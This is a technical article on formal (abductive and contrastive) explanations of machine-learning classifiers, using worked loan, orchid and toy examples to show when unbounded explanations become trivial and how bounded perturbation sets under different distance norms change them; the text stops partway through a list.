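# Unbounded and bounded perturbations in formal explanations of classifiers

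## What a formal explanation of a classifier guarantees

A formal explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features that provably fixes the decision. As long as those features keep their values, the classifier returns the same answer even if the other features change. Research on such explanations belongs to explainable AI, which aims to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people, and uses methods from logic and automated reasoning. A formal explanation makes a claim about every input that shares the listed features, whereas most popular explanation methods estimate how much each feature mattered. Anyone with the classifier and enough computing time can check this claim. Under the original definition, the explanation is unbounded, meaning the remaining features can take any of their possible values. A bounded explanation covers only changes within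 a stated limit around the original input.

### Sufficient sets

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes. It may be a decision tree, a neural network or a model that computes probabilities, but Darwiche (2023) points out in *Logic for Explainable AI* that, for explanation, all of these are mappings from inputs to classes. An input consists of features numbered 1 to m. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, such as {yes, no}, the four blood types or an interval of real numbers. The instance is the input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) whose classification needs explaining, together with its class c.

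Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, write the classifier as κ, so that κ(v) = c. A set of features X is sufficient for the prediction if the following holds:

> for all x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The feature space contains every combination of values from the domains, even those that do not occur in practice. A nineteen-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of work experience counts as a possible counterexample if the domains for age and experience include those values.

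The set of all m features always passes this test, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature, and its class is c. An explanation that lists the whole input is therefore always correct but uninformative, so the definition needs a second condition. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Every decision has at least one, because we can start from the full set and remove features until removing any other would make the set insufficient.

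The same object is also called a prime implicant explanation, a PI-explanation or a sufficient reason. The older papers use "sufficient reason" only for minimal sufficient sets, while *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses it for any sufficient set and treats minimality as a separate requirement.

### A loan rule with three features

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant offers collateral (x₁), or has both a steady income (x₂) and a clean repayment record (x₃). The classifier has three yes/no features, and κ(x) = approve exactly when x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) is true. One applicant has all three and gets the loan. With so few features, we can easily test every subset by hand.

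| Features held at "yes" | Approval guaranteed? | Refused applicant who shares them |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | has none of the three |
| collateral | yes | |
| income | no | has a steady income only |
| record | no | has a clean record only |
| collateral, income | yes | |
| collateral, record | yes | |
| income, record | yes | |
| all three | yes | |

Five of the eight sets are sufficient, and two of those, {collateral} and {income, record}, are abductive explanations. The first is about as good as an explanation gets. It is a single fact that the applicant can understand, and she can learn from it that losing her job or missing a payment would not have changed this decision. The guarantee is unbounded, and here that doesn't make the explanation any longer.

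The table also shows monotonicity, a property that most algorithms in the field depend on. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, because each added feature narrows the collection of inputs that agree with v on the set, and a guarantee that holds for the larger collection also holds for the smaller one. Monotonicity makes it easy to check whether a sufficient set X is minimal. If some smaller subset of X is sufficient, it lacks at least one feature of X, and removing only that feature from X also leaves a sufficient set. An algorithm can therefore try removing the features of X one at a time instead of checking its exponentially many subsets.

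### Subset-minimal and smallest explanations

Both explanations of the loan decision are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would leave a set that is no longer sufficient. Only {collateral} is smallest, meaning that no other sufficient set has fewer features. A smallest explanation is always subset-minimal, but as the loan example shows, a subset-minimal explanation is not always smallest. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a similar example from university admissions. A first-time applicant has work experience and good grades and has passed the entrance exam. Each of three sets of these features is sufficient for admission: work experience and grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and grades, first-time status and the exam.

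People generally find short explanations easier to use, but the smallest explanation is much harder to compute than a subset-minimal one and often only modestly shorter. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed both kinds for small neural networks. On voting records from the US House of Representatives, with 16 features, subset-minimal explanations averaged 4.56 features and smallest ones 3.46. On a breast cancer dataset with 9 features, the averages were 5.15 and 4.86. They concluded that the advantage of the smallest explanation was questionable given the extra computing time. The term "abductive explanation" on its own usually means a subset-minimal one.

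A single instance can have a great many such explanations. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) counted 482,185,073,664 for one image of a handwritten digit classified by a decision tree, and some of them differed on many pixels. Each is correct. A reader who sees only one learns that its features were enough, but cannot infer that a feature missing from it was irrelevant. The approved applicant who sees only {collateral} might wrongly conclude that her income and record could never have helped.

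### Contrastive explanations and duality

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have to be different. A contrastive explanation addresses that question: it is a minimal set of features Y whose change, with all others held fixed, can alter the prediction. Before minimality, the condition on Y is:

> there is an x in the feature space such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

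The condition is met if at least one change to the features changes the class, even if other changes to them do not. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes a patient, Susan, whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. She is over 55 and overweight and has blood type A, and {weight, blood type} is one of her contrastive explanations. Changing these features to normal weight and type AB flips the decision, but changing them to underweight and type B does not.

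For the approved loan, the contrastive explanations are {collateral, income} and {collateral, record}. No single change would have led to a refusal.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of the sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They built on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults. In the loan case, the contrastive explanations are {collateral, income} and {collateral, record}. Their minimal hitting sets are {collateral} and {income, record}, which are the two abductive explanations in the table.

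To prove the theorem, first suppose X contains no feature from some contrastive explanation Y. Then all the features in Y can change while X stays fixed, and some such change alters the class, so X is not sufficient. Now suppose X contains a feature from every contrastive explanation. Any input with a different class differs from v on a set of features that includes a whole contrastive explanation, so it differs from v on at least one feature in X. Every input that agrees with v on X therefore has the same class as v, which means X is sufficient.

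Susan's only other contrastive explanation is {age}, so duality gives her abductive explanations, {age, blood type} and {age, weight}, without querying the classifier again. Duality also helps find smallest explanations. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing contrastive examples and then a minimum hitting set for them is often faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

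### Adversarial examples, distances and verifiers

An adversarial example is an allowed change of the input that alters the prediction. Robustness researchers usually allow only small changes. They fix a distance and a radius ε, and ask whether some x within ε of v has κ(x) ≠ c. If there is none, the classifier is ε-robust at v. Huang and Marques-Silva use a toy classifier with three real-valued features that returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. At the instance (1, 1, 1), moving x₁ down to 0 or up to 2 gives an adversarial example. A set of features X is sufficient exactly when no allowed input that agrees with v on X is an adversarial example.

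Four distance measures are common. The l₀ distance counts the features that differ, regardless of the size of the differences. The l₁ distance adds up the absolute differences, l₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, and l∞ is the largest difference in any single feature. If an input changes by 0.3 in one feature and 0.4 in another, with the rest unchanged, its l₀ distance from the original is 2, its l₁ distance 0.7, its l₂ distance 0.5 and its l∞ distance 0.4. The choice of distance greatly affects which changes are allowed. Under an l∞ limit of 0.1, every pixel of an image can shift slightly at the same time, whereas under an l₀ limit of 3, three pixels can change completely but the rest must stay the same.

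A verifier is a program that can prove that a given set of inputs contains no adversarial example. Random testing cannot prove this, because an untested input might be adversarial. One common method translates the classifier into a system of constraints, adds the requirement that the class differ from c, and passes the result to a solver. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that there is none, the classifier predicts c throughout the set. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches an answer, while an incomplete one may stop without one.

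### Where the guarantee came from

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the field to two research teams working independently. Both were reacting to heuristic explainers such as LIME and SHAP. LIME samples inputs near the instance and fits a simpler model to the classifier's predictions on them, while SHAP gives each feature a numerical share of the credit for the prediction. Neither method guarantees anything about inputs it did not try. Marques-Silva objects that such an explanation can be consistent with different predictions, even with both an approved and a declined loan. Under the loan rule, if a heuristic highlighted "steady income" for the approved applicant, its explanation would fit a refused applicant equally well.

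Marques-Silva also calls heuristic explanations useless in practice for this reason, which is too strong. Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, had found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and the output of SHAP, so SHAP does reflect something real about the classifier. But users have no way to tell when it is wrong.

Shih and colleagues were motivated by accountability in cases such as a declined loan, a rejected academic application and a recommendation for surgery, where the reason for a decision bears on blame and legal responsibility. They compiled Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams, which test features in a fixed order and reproduce the classifier's decision on every input. From the diagram they extracted prime implicants, which in Boolean logic are minimal combinations of conditions that make a formula true. They described anchors, a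 heuristic published shortly before, as related to their own explanations but probabilistic. The drawback of compilation is that the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The paper by Ignatiev and colleagues followed six months later and dropped the compilation. Its method requires only a classifier that can be written as constraints and a solver that can decide whether a set of feature values entails the prediction. The term "abductive" comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation, here the prediction, back to hypotheses that would entail it. The paper focused on safety-critical uses, where a user may need some certification that a model behaves correctly. It also proposed using the solver to validate heuristic explanations from other methods and remove unnecessary features from them.

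*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) adopts the term "sufficient reason" and applies the idea to fairness. In its admissions example, an applicant passes the entrance exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. Passing the exam and coming from that hometown are together sufficient for admission, so the classifier would have admitted her even with poor grades. An auditor can state that counterfactual with certainty, and the presence of hometown in a sufficient reason is a warning about the classifier. The paper also names two ways heuristic explanations can be wrong. An optimistic explanation is a strict subset of a sufficient reason, so its features don't guarantee the decision, while a pessimistic one is a strict superset, so it includes unnecessary features.

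Explanations that carry this guarantee can be large, as the first experiments with neural networks showed. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and the subset-minimal explanations still kept 60.5% of the features on average across twelve tabular datasets. For images of handwritten digits, the explanations kept about 64% of the features, or some 500 of 784 pixels. On nine of the twelve tabular datasets, at least one instance had an explanation that included every feature.

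## Testing whether the unbounded guarantee forces in every feature

Some of the explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed contained every feature. *FAME* (2026), which presents an explanation method for neural networks, calls the full set a trivial explanation, as do other papers in the field. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that the full set doesn't always satisfy the definition, because an explanation must be minimal. It still does whenever no smaller set is sufficient. A simple test can detect this case without computing an explanation first.

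### The one-feature test

Take the instance, change one feature to another value in its domain, and leave the rest alone. If every feature has some value that alters the prediction in this way, the explanation is trivial. If even one feature has no such value, a shorter explanation exists. Writing F for the set of all features, the exact statement is:

> F is an abductive explanation of κ(v) = c if and only if, for every feature i, some x in the feature space differs from v only in feature i and has κ(x) ≠ c. F is then the only abductive explanation.

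The full set F is always sufficient, so we only need to check whether it is minimal. Any smaller sufficient set lacks some feature i, and by monotonicity it stays sufficient when we add every other missing feature, which gives F without i. So F is minimal exactly when none of the m sets that leave out a single feature is sufficient. F without i is insufficient exactly when some input agrees with v on every feature except i and has a different class, and that input is the x in the statement. If F is minimal, it is also unique, because any other sufficient set would lack some feature i, and F without i would then be sufficient too.

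With 30 features, the test therefore involves 30 sets instead of more than a billion. The same result follows from duality. A feature that can change the prediction on its own is a contrastive explanation of size one, so every hitting set must contain it. If every feature can do this, the only hitting set is F.

The argument also works for a single feature. If changing i alone can alter the prediction, no set without i is sufficient, so i belongs to every abductive explanation. If it can't, F without i is sufficient, so some abductive explanation lacks i. Audemard and colleagues call the features in every abductive explanation necessary. Their example is a decision tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids using four yes/no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (a branching pattern). For a plant with all four, growth pattern is the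 only feature that alters the classification when changed alone. It is also the only feature in both of the plant's abductive explanations, {fragrant, sympodial} and {leaves, large flowers, sympodial}. The number of necessary features is a lower limit on the length of any abductive explanation.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) says an explanation is trivial "if perturbing any feature in input x can change the prediction". Here "any" has to mean "each", because the orchid has one feature that can change the prediction on its own, yet its shortest explanation has only two of the four features.

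The test resembles the usual way of computing an explanation, which *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes. A program starts from the complete instance and tries to remove features one at a time, keeping a feature if a solver finds a counterexample without it. Unlike in the test, a removed feature stays free during all later checks. The approved loan applicant, for example, has two explanations, {collateral} and {income, record}. If the program tries collateral first, it removes that feature and then has to keep both income and record. Yet neither of them can change the decision alone while the other features keep their values. A feature can therefore appear in the computed explanation without being necessary. The two procedures coincide only when the program removes nothing, because each of its checks then frees exactly one feature.

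### Linear classifiers

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and returns class c exactly when s(x) ≥ 0. The margin is the score s(v) at the instance v. Changing feature i by t changes the score by wᵢt.

If the features range over all real numbers, every feature with a non-zero weight is necessary, because moving feature i slightly further than s(v)/|wᵢ| in the direction that lowers the score makes the score negative. Features with weight zero never affect the score, so an explanation can omit all of them. The only unbounded explanation is therefore the set of features with non-zero weights, which is shorter than the input unless the classifier uses every feature. But this set is the same for every instance, so it doesn't show why this particular input got its class.

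Any feature with a nonzero weight belongs to the explanation, however small the weight. Suppose a bank's linear model gives years of work experience a weight of 0.001 and an applicant passes with a margin of 5. Experience belongs to her explanation because the model would refuse her if it were lowered by slightly more than 5,000 years.

Finite ranges rule out moves like that. If feature i must stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, the most it can lower the score is

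> aᵢ = wᵢ(vᵢ − lᵢ) if wᵢ is positive, and aᵢ = |wᵢ|(uᵢ − vᵢ) if wᵢ is negative.

Feature i is necessary only if aᵢ exceeds the margin. Because the score is a sum, the worst-case changes from several free features add up. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the aᵢ of the features outside it total at most the margin.

Suppose three features range from 0 to 1 and a classifier approves when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ reaches a threshold. For the instance (1, 1, 1) the total is 6, and changing x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone can lower it by at most 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

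| Threshold | Margin | Necessary features | Explanations on the range 0 to 1 | Explanation on all real numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.5 | none | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | all | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The explanation grows as the instance gets closer to the threshold. In the last row it is trivial even on the finite range, because the applicant passes so narrowly that losing any point could reverse the decision.

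Feature ranges also affect explanations of non-linear classifiers. The toy classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. If the features can take any real value, the explanation at (1, 1, 1) contains all three, because setting x₁ to 0 changes the class, and so does raising either x₂ or x₃ above 3. If every feature instead ranges from 0 to 2, x₂ + x₃ never exceeds 4, so holding x₁ at 1 is enough to guarantee class 1. The guarantee covers the whole feature space in both cases, so the explanation is smaller only because the declared domains are narrower.

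### Trivial explanations with two values per feature

Explanations can be trivial even when each feature has only two possible values, as the parity function shows. Parity takes n bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one bit changes the number of ones by one, which changes the output. Every feature therefore passes the one-feature test at every instance, and every explanation is trivial.

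A trivial explanation isn't always a defect of the method, either. If a bank approves only applicants who meet all ten of its requirements, the explanation of an approval has to list all ten, and an applicant may well want to know that. If an applicant misses two requirements, the explanation of the refusal lists only one, since missing either is enough to be refused. Under parity, no proper subset of the features ever determines the output, so every explanation is the same full list of features and is of no use.

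If the unbounded explanation is trivial, limiting the number of features that may change leaves it trivial. The test uses only inputs that differ from v in one feature, and any l₀ limit of at least 1 allows all of them. A bound can shorten the explanation only by excluding some of these single-feature changes, for instance by limiting how far each feature can move.

An explanation can leave out features even when the domain is infinite. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two integers of any size and returns class 2 only when both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), the model returns class 1, and either integer alone explains this because the other can be any integer without changing the class.

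### Why text is especially prone to trivial explanations

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, ran into this problem with natural language processing (NLP) networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. An embedding first turns each word into a vector, in their case a list of five real numbers, and the network works on those vectors. The explanation is a set of words, so one "feature" is a whole vector.

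If an unbounded explanation leaves out a word, that word's vector can move anywhere in five-dimensional space, including to points that correspond to no word. For a linear classifier, the explanation must therefore include the word unless all five of the word's weights are zero. The reasoning for neural networks is similar but less clean. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which output the larger of their input and zero. As a word's vector moves outward along a straight line, every unit eventually stops switching between the two. From then on, the predicted class's lead over a rival class changes at a constant rate, and if the lead is shrinking, a long enough move reverses the prediction. A single real number can move in only two directions, but a vector can move in infinitely many, and the prediction can be reversed if the lead keeps shrinking in just one of them. Some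 words may still be safe to leave out, because the lead can also grow or level off in every direction.

La Malfa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the input space being "continuous and high-dimensional". An input can be high-dimensional because each feature consists of many numbers or because there are many features, and these have opposite effects on the test. A feature that consists of more numbers can more easily change the prediction on its own. Having more features makes it harder to get a trivial explanation, which includes all of them, because every feature must be able to change the prediction on its own. An image with 784 separate pixels is high-dimensional because it has many features, and its explanation will often leave out at least a few pixels.

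La Malfa and colleagues write that if any change to a word were allowed, the explanation would "in most cases" be the entire text. They don't give a count, but they give one example, the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". Even when each omitted word's vector can move by at most 0.1, the review's smallest explanation contains all ten words. Their networks had at most six layers and about 20,000 parameters, so this result doesn't require a large model.

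The bounded explanation of the review also shows that its unbounded explanation is trivial. The proof of the one-feature test still works if x has to come from a perturbation set instead of the whole feature space. So at radius 0.1, each of the ten words can be moved by 0.1 or less in a way that changes the prediction while the other nine stay fixed. Those ten moves are still allowed at any larger radius and with no limit, so the explanation of this review is trivial for every perturbation set that contains them.

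Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, in general, if changing a set of features can alter the prediction within one radius, it can also do so within any larger radius. A larger radius can turn a short explanation into a trivial one. They sketch a classifier on two features between 0 and 1 that returns class 1 at the instance (1, 1) and class 0 at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose it returns class 1 everywhere else. Within l∞ distance 0.5, the only adversarial example is (0.5, 0.5), which changes both features, so holding either one fixed is enough to guarantee class 1. Within distance 1, changing either feature alone can alter the prediction, so the explanation must contain both.

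One review with a trivial explanation doesn't establish how common such explanations are. The claim about most texts is plausible given how much freedom a word vector has, but it is based on experience with a few small networks. The embeddings may also have contributed, because La Malfa and colleagues trained them on the sentiment task itself. This groups words by the class they indicate, so a fairly small change to a word's vector may move it from the positive to the negative side. They ran most of their experiments with boxes around each word's nearest neighbours instead of balls of a fixed radius.

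### Cases where the unbounded explanation is shorter

In the simplest case, an unbounded explanation is shorter than the input because the classifier ignores a feature. Changing that feature never alters a prediction, so no abductive explanation includes it.

Which features a decision tree ignores depends on the instance. A tree classifies an input by following one path from the root to a leaf, testing a feature at each step. The features on that path form a sufficient set, because any input with the same values on them ends up at the same leaf, whatever its other values are. If there are 40 features and the tree tests at most six on any path, every instance has an explanation of at most six features, so no instance has a trivial explanation. An instance may also have longer explanations that use features off its path. The path can contain unnecessary features. For example, the orchid's path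 tests all four features, although two or three of them are enough.

Neural networks usually make some use of every input, so only the test or an actual computation can settle the question. For the small networks of Ignatiev and colleagues, subset-minimal explanations varied greatly in length, as this selection from their twelve datasets shows:

| Dataset | Features | Shortest | Average | Longest |
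|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 3 | 4.56 | 11 |
| spect | 22 | 3 | 7.31 | 20 |
| australian | 14 | 1 | 8.79 | 14 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 6 | 11.42 | 19 |
| backache | 32 | 13 | 19.28 | 26 |
| auto | 25 | 14 | 19.99 | 25 |
| glass | 9 | 4 | 7.82 | 9 |

On the "australian" dataset, one instance needed a single feature and another needed all 14. It therefore makes little sense to say that a network has trivial explanations in general, and the test has to be run separately for each instance.

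These results also illustrate the uniqueness part of the theorem. When a subset-minimal explanation contains every feature, it is the only explanation, so it is also the smallest. Ignatiev and colleagues managed to compute smallest explanations for all instances of nine datasets. In seven of them, the longest subset-minimal explanation was the full input, and so was the longest of the smallest explanations. For those inputs, the extra time needed to compute a smallest explanation could not have shortened the result.

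For images of handwritten digits, the average explanation kept between 46.4% and 80.3% of the pixels, depending on the network and the pair of digits it had to tell apart. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that in an image of a zero, some pixels could vary together across the full brightness range (a 100% perturbation) without affecting the prediction.

### Large explanations that are not trivial

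An explanation with 500 of 784 pixels is about as hard to read as one with all 784, and may be no more useful in practice. But it may be possible to shorten the 500-pixel explanation, while the full one can't be shortened without changing the guarantee.

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 features, each of which can lower the score by at most 0.01, and an instance has a margin of 0.255. No feature can change the prediction alone, so none is necessary. Any 25 features can be left out, since together they lower the score by at most 0.25, but leaving out 26 could lower it by 0.26 and change the prediction. Every abductive explanation therefore has exactly 75 features, and there are about 2.4 × 10²³ of them. All 75 features in an explanation look important, although any of them could have been replaced by one of the other 25. The explanations are long because many small effects add up, which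 testing one feature at a time can't detect.

A better algorithm would not find a shorter explanation in this example, because all the explanations have the same length. In other cases the lengths often differ. The plant in the orchid example has one explanation with two features and another with three, and a program could return either. An explanation can also be long because the verifier left some queries unresolved. Neither cause applies to a trivial explanation, because a different traversal order or a faster solver would return the same full set. Only a change to the question, such as a smaller perturbation set, narrower domains, different features or a weaker guarantee, can make the explanation shorter.

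Grouping features does not by itself prevent trivial explanations. Suppose changing any single pixel can alter the prediction, and a user merges the pixels into 20 regions. Changing any one region can then alter the prediction too, so the explanation contains all 20 regions and is still trivial. Merging can even make a nontrivial explanation trivial, because changing a whole region may alter the prediction when changing any one of its pixels would not.

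### Running the test

The procedure is a search for one adversarial example per feature.

1. Write down what counts as one feature and which values it can take.
2. For each feature, fix all the others at their values in the instance and search the whole domain of the free one for a value that alters the prediction.
3. Record whether the search found an adversarial example, proved that there is none, or ran out of time.
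4. If every feature has an adversarial example, the explanation is trivial. If there is a proof for even one feature that none exists, the explanation is not trivial.

When all domains are finite, this test needs no verifier. Running the classifier on every alternative value of each feature, one feature at a time, is enough. For an image of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, that means 784 × 255 = 199,920 inputs. For real-valued features, a quick search for adversarial examples can come first, so that the verifier only has to check the features for which the search finds none.

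Showing that an explanation is trivial takes m adversarial examples, and anyone can confirm each of them by running the classifier once. A single feature that can be left out is enough to show that the explanation is not trivial, but if that feature is real-valued, a verifier has to prove that it can be left out. Someone who only wants to know whether the explanation is trivial should start with the features that seem least likely to matter, because proving that any one of them can be left out settles the question.

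The algorithm of Huang and Marques-Silva keeps a feature in the explanation whenever the verifier times out on it. This is safe when computing a sufficient set, since the guarantee still holds. But a result that contains every feature doesn't show that the guarantee requires all of them, because some may have been kept only due to timeouts.

The domains also affect how widely a result applies. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines abductive explanations of neural networks over a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and solvers commonly work with such limits. An adversarial example found within the limits remains one if they are widened, but a proof that none exists covers only the stated range. If the limits are the lowest and highest values in the training data, a feature shown to be harmless within them could still change the prediction for a customer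 whose values fall slightly outside.

Continuing after the first proof can be worthwhile because the complete search identifies all the necessary features. If 60 of 100 features are necessary, every explanation has at least 60. One more query, with those 60 fixed and the other 40 free, shows whether the 60 are sufficient together. If they are, they form the only abductive explanation.

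## Choosing which changes to the input to guard against

If the unbounded explanation of a decision is trivial, we can ask for a weaker guarantee that covers only the changes we care about. For example, a bank may worry about small errors in an applicant's reported income but not about the possibility that she earns a thousand times more. Whoever produces the explanation has to define the relevant changes as a set, and the guarantee doesn't apply to changes outside that set.

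### The definition relative to a perturbation set

Let P(v) be the perturbation set, a collection of inputs from the feature space that includes the instance v. A set of features X is sufficient relative to P(v) if:

> for all x in P(v): if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A bounded explanation is a set X of features that meets this condition but no longer meets it if we remove any feature. When P(v) is the whole feature space, the condition is the original one, so the unbounded explanation is a special case. If P(v) contains no adversarial example, we don't need to hold any feature fixed, so the explanation is empty.

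*FAME* uses this general form, with any perturbation set. Huang and Marques-Silva define the distance-restricted version, in which P(v) contains every x in the feature space whose distance from v is at most ε. P(v) stays inside the feature space, so a black pixel can only get brighter. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) instead allows any real vector within the distance limit, including vectors with pixel values darker than black. These impossible inputs can only make an explanation longer, since each one is another potential adversarial example.

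A set of features that is sufficient relative to P(v) is also sufficient relative to any subset of P(v). An explanation that is sufficient for unbounded perturbations therefore stays sufficient under any bound, although it may then contain features that we could drop.

Monotonicity and duality still hold under the restriction. Adding a feature to X still narrows the set of inputs we have to check. For duality, a contrastive explanation becomes a minimal set Y of features such that some x in P(v) differs from v only on Y and has another class. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the bounded abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the bounded contrastive ones, and vice versa. Their proof is for distance balls, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the set. Algorithms can therefore still remove features one at a time. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) presents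 methods for enumerating distance-restricted explanations of both kinds.

### What each distance allows

Under an l∞ bound of ε, each free feature can change by up to ε, regardless of the others. The perturbation set is then a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, which is convenient for most verifiers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* starts from a general perturbation set and then uses only l∞ balls, and *FAME* gives imperceptible noise as a typical use for them. The drawback is that the same ε applies to every feature, so an ε of 1 allows a change of one year in age but also one euro in income. We can fix this by rescaling the features or giving each one its own limit, and the set remains a box.

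Under l₁ and l₂, a single limit applies to all the free features together, so a large change in one leaves less room for changes in the others. The l₁ distance suits a limit on the total change, for example if a bank knows that errors across several spending categories add up to at most 500 euros. The l₂ distance suits inputs whose individual coordinates have no meaning, such as word embeddings, because it treats all directions alike. Wu and colleagues allow any of these three distances, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also states its definition for a general ball.

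The linear classifier shows the difference. If the free features have room to move, the most they can lower the score is:

| Distance | Largest drop in the score |
|---|---|
| l₁ | ε times the largest \|wᵢ\| among the free features |
| l₂ | ε times the square root of the sum of their wᵢ² |
| l∞ | ε times the sum of their \|wᵢ\| |

The worst case under an l₁ bound changes only the most influential free feature, by the full amount allowed, while under an l∞ bound it changes every free feature at once in the direction that weakens the prediction.

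The strictness of a guarantee therefore depends on the norm as well as the radius. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image shifts by 0.05, the l∞ distance is 0.05, but the l₂ distance is 1.4 and the l₁ distance is 39.2. At the same radius, the l₁ ball lies inside the l₂ ball, which lies inside the l∞ ball, so a guarantee for the l∞ ball also holds for the other two.

The l₀ distance counts how many features change and ignores how far each one moves, so it suits input errors of unknown size, such as when at most two fields on a form are wrong. It also handles features without a numerical scale, such as blood type. If we coded A as 1, B as 2 and AB as 3, the other distances would put A closer to B than to AB, even though blood types have no such order. The l₀ distance counts a switch from A to either type as one change.

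Huang and Marques-Silva note that an l₀ limit equal to the number of features gives the unbounded definition. A lower limit can also give an unbounded guarantee. For example, if an explanation leaves ten features free, a limit of ten excludes no changes to them. *FAME* uses this by combining the two kinds of limit, so that each feature may change by at most ε and only a given number may change. As long as the program frees no more features than that number, the result also holds for the full l∞ ball.

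### The three-feature example at every radius

The toy classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At the instance (1, 1, 1), the unbounded explanation is trivial, but they show that the explanation within l₁ distance 1 is {1}. The thresholds below are derived here from the definition, not taken from their paper.

At the instance, 4x₁ exceeds x₂ + x₃ by 2. Lowering x₁ by one unit reduces this margin by 4, while raising x₂ or x₃ by one unit reduces it by only 1. The smallest attack under l₁ therefore changes only x₁.

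- **Radius up to 0.5.** The attack uses up at most 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the inequality still holds. No allowed change alters the class, and the explanation is empty.
- **Above 0.5 and up to 2.** Lowering x₁ to just under 0.5 now alters the class, so every explanation contains feature 1. With x₁ held at 1, x₂ + x₃ can rise from 2 to at most 4, which still satisfies the inequality. The only explanation is {1}.
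- **Above 2.** Raising x₂ alone to just over 3 alters the class, and so does raising x₃ alone. Every feature is now necessary, and the explanation is {1, 2, 3}.

A radius just above 2 is therefore enough to produce the trivial explanation.

Repeating the calculation for the other distances gives the following table, in which each range includes its upper end but not its lower one.

| Explanations | l₁ | l₂ | l∞ |
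|---|---|---|---|
| empty | up to 0.5 | up to 0.471 | up to 0.333 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} | never | 0.471 to 0.485 | 0.333 to 0.4 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | never | 0.485 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| {1} | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.414 | 0.5 to 1 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} | never | 1.414 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | above 2 | above 2 | above 2 |

Under l₀, even a limit of one changed feature gives {1, 2, 3}, because each feature can alter the class on its own.

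In the second row, where the l∞ radius is 0.35, holding x₃ fixed is enough to guarantee class 1, although x₁ has four times as much influence. An attack this small can change the class only if it moves all three features, so holding any one of them fixed prevents it. An explanation at a small radius can therefore consist of a feature that has little influence by itself.

We can check duality at an l∞ radius of 1.5. The contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, because changing x₁ alone can change the class, while x₂ and x₃ have to change together. The minimal hitting sets of these explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which match the table.

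Huang and Marques-Silva also write that the number of abductive explanations never decreases as the radius grows, but in the l∞ column it falls from three to two to one before rising again. Their proof covers only the sets of features that can alter the prediction.

### Boxes around neighbouring words

For text, people usually think of a change as a different word. La Malfa and colleagues consider two perturbation sets for a word left out of the explanation. The first is a ball of radius ε around the word's vector. Each left-out word has its own ball, so leaving out another word doesn't reduce how far the others can move, whichever distance is used inside the ball. They point out that the ball comes from computer vision, where ε is a change in pixel intensity, and that later work on text moved to sets based on actual word replacements. A radius of 0.1 has no comparable meaning in an embedding,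 because the ball might contain many other words in a crowded region and none in a sparse one.

Their second set is the k-nearest-neighbour box, which they build in three steps:

1. Find the k words whose vectors are closest to the original word's vector, using an ordinary distance or cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two vectors). The word itself, at distance zero, counts as one of them.
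2. For each coordinate of the embedding, record the lowest and highest values among these words.
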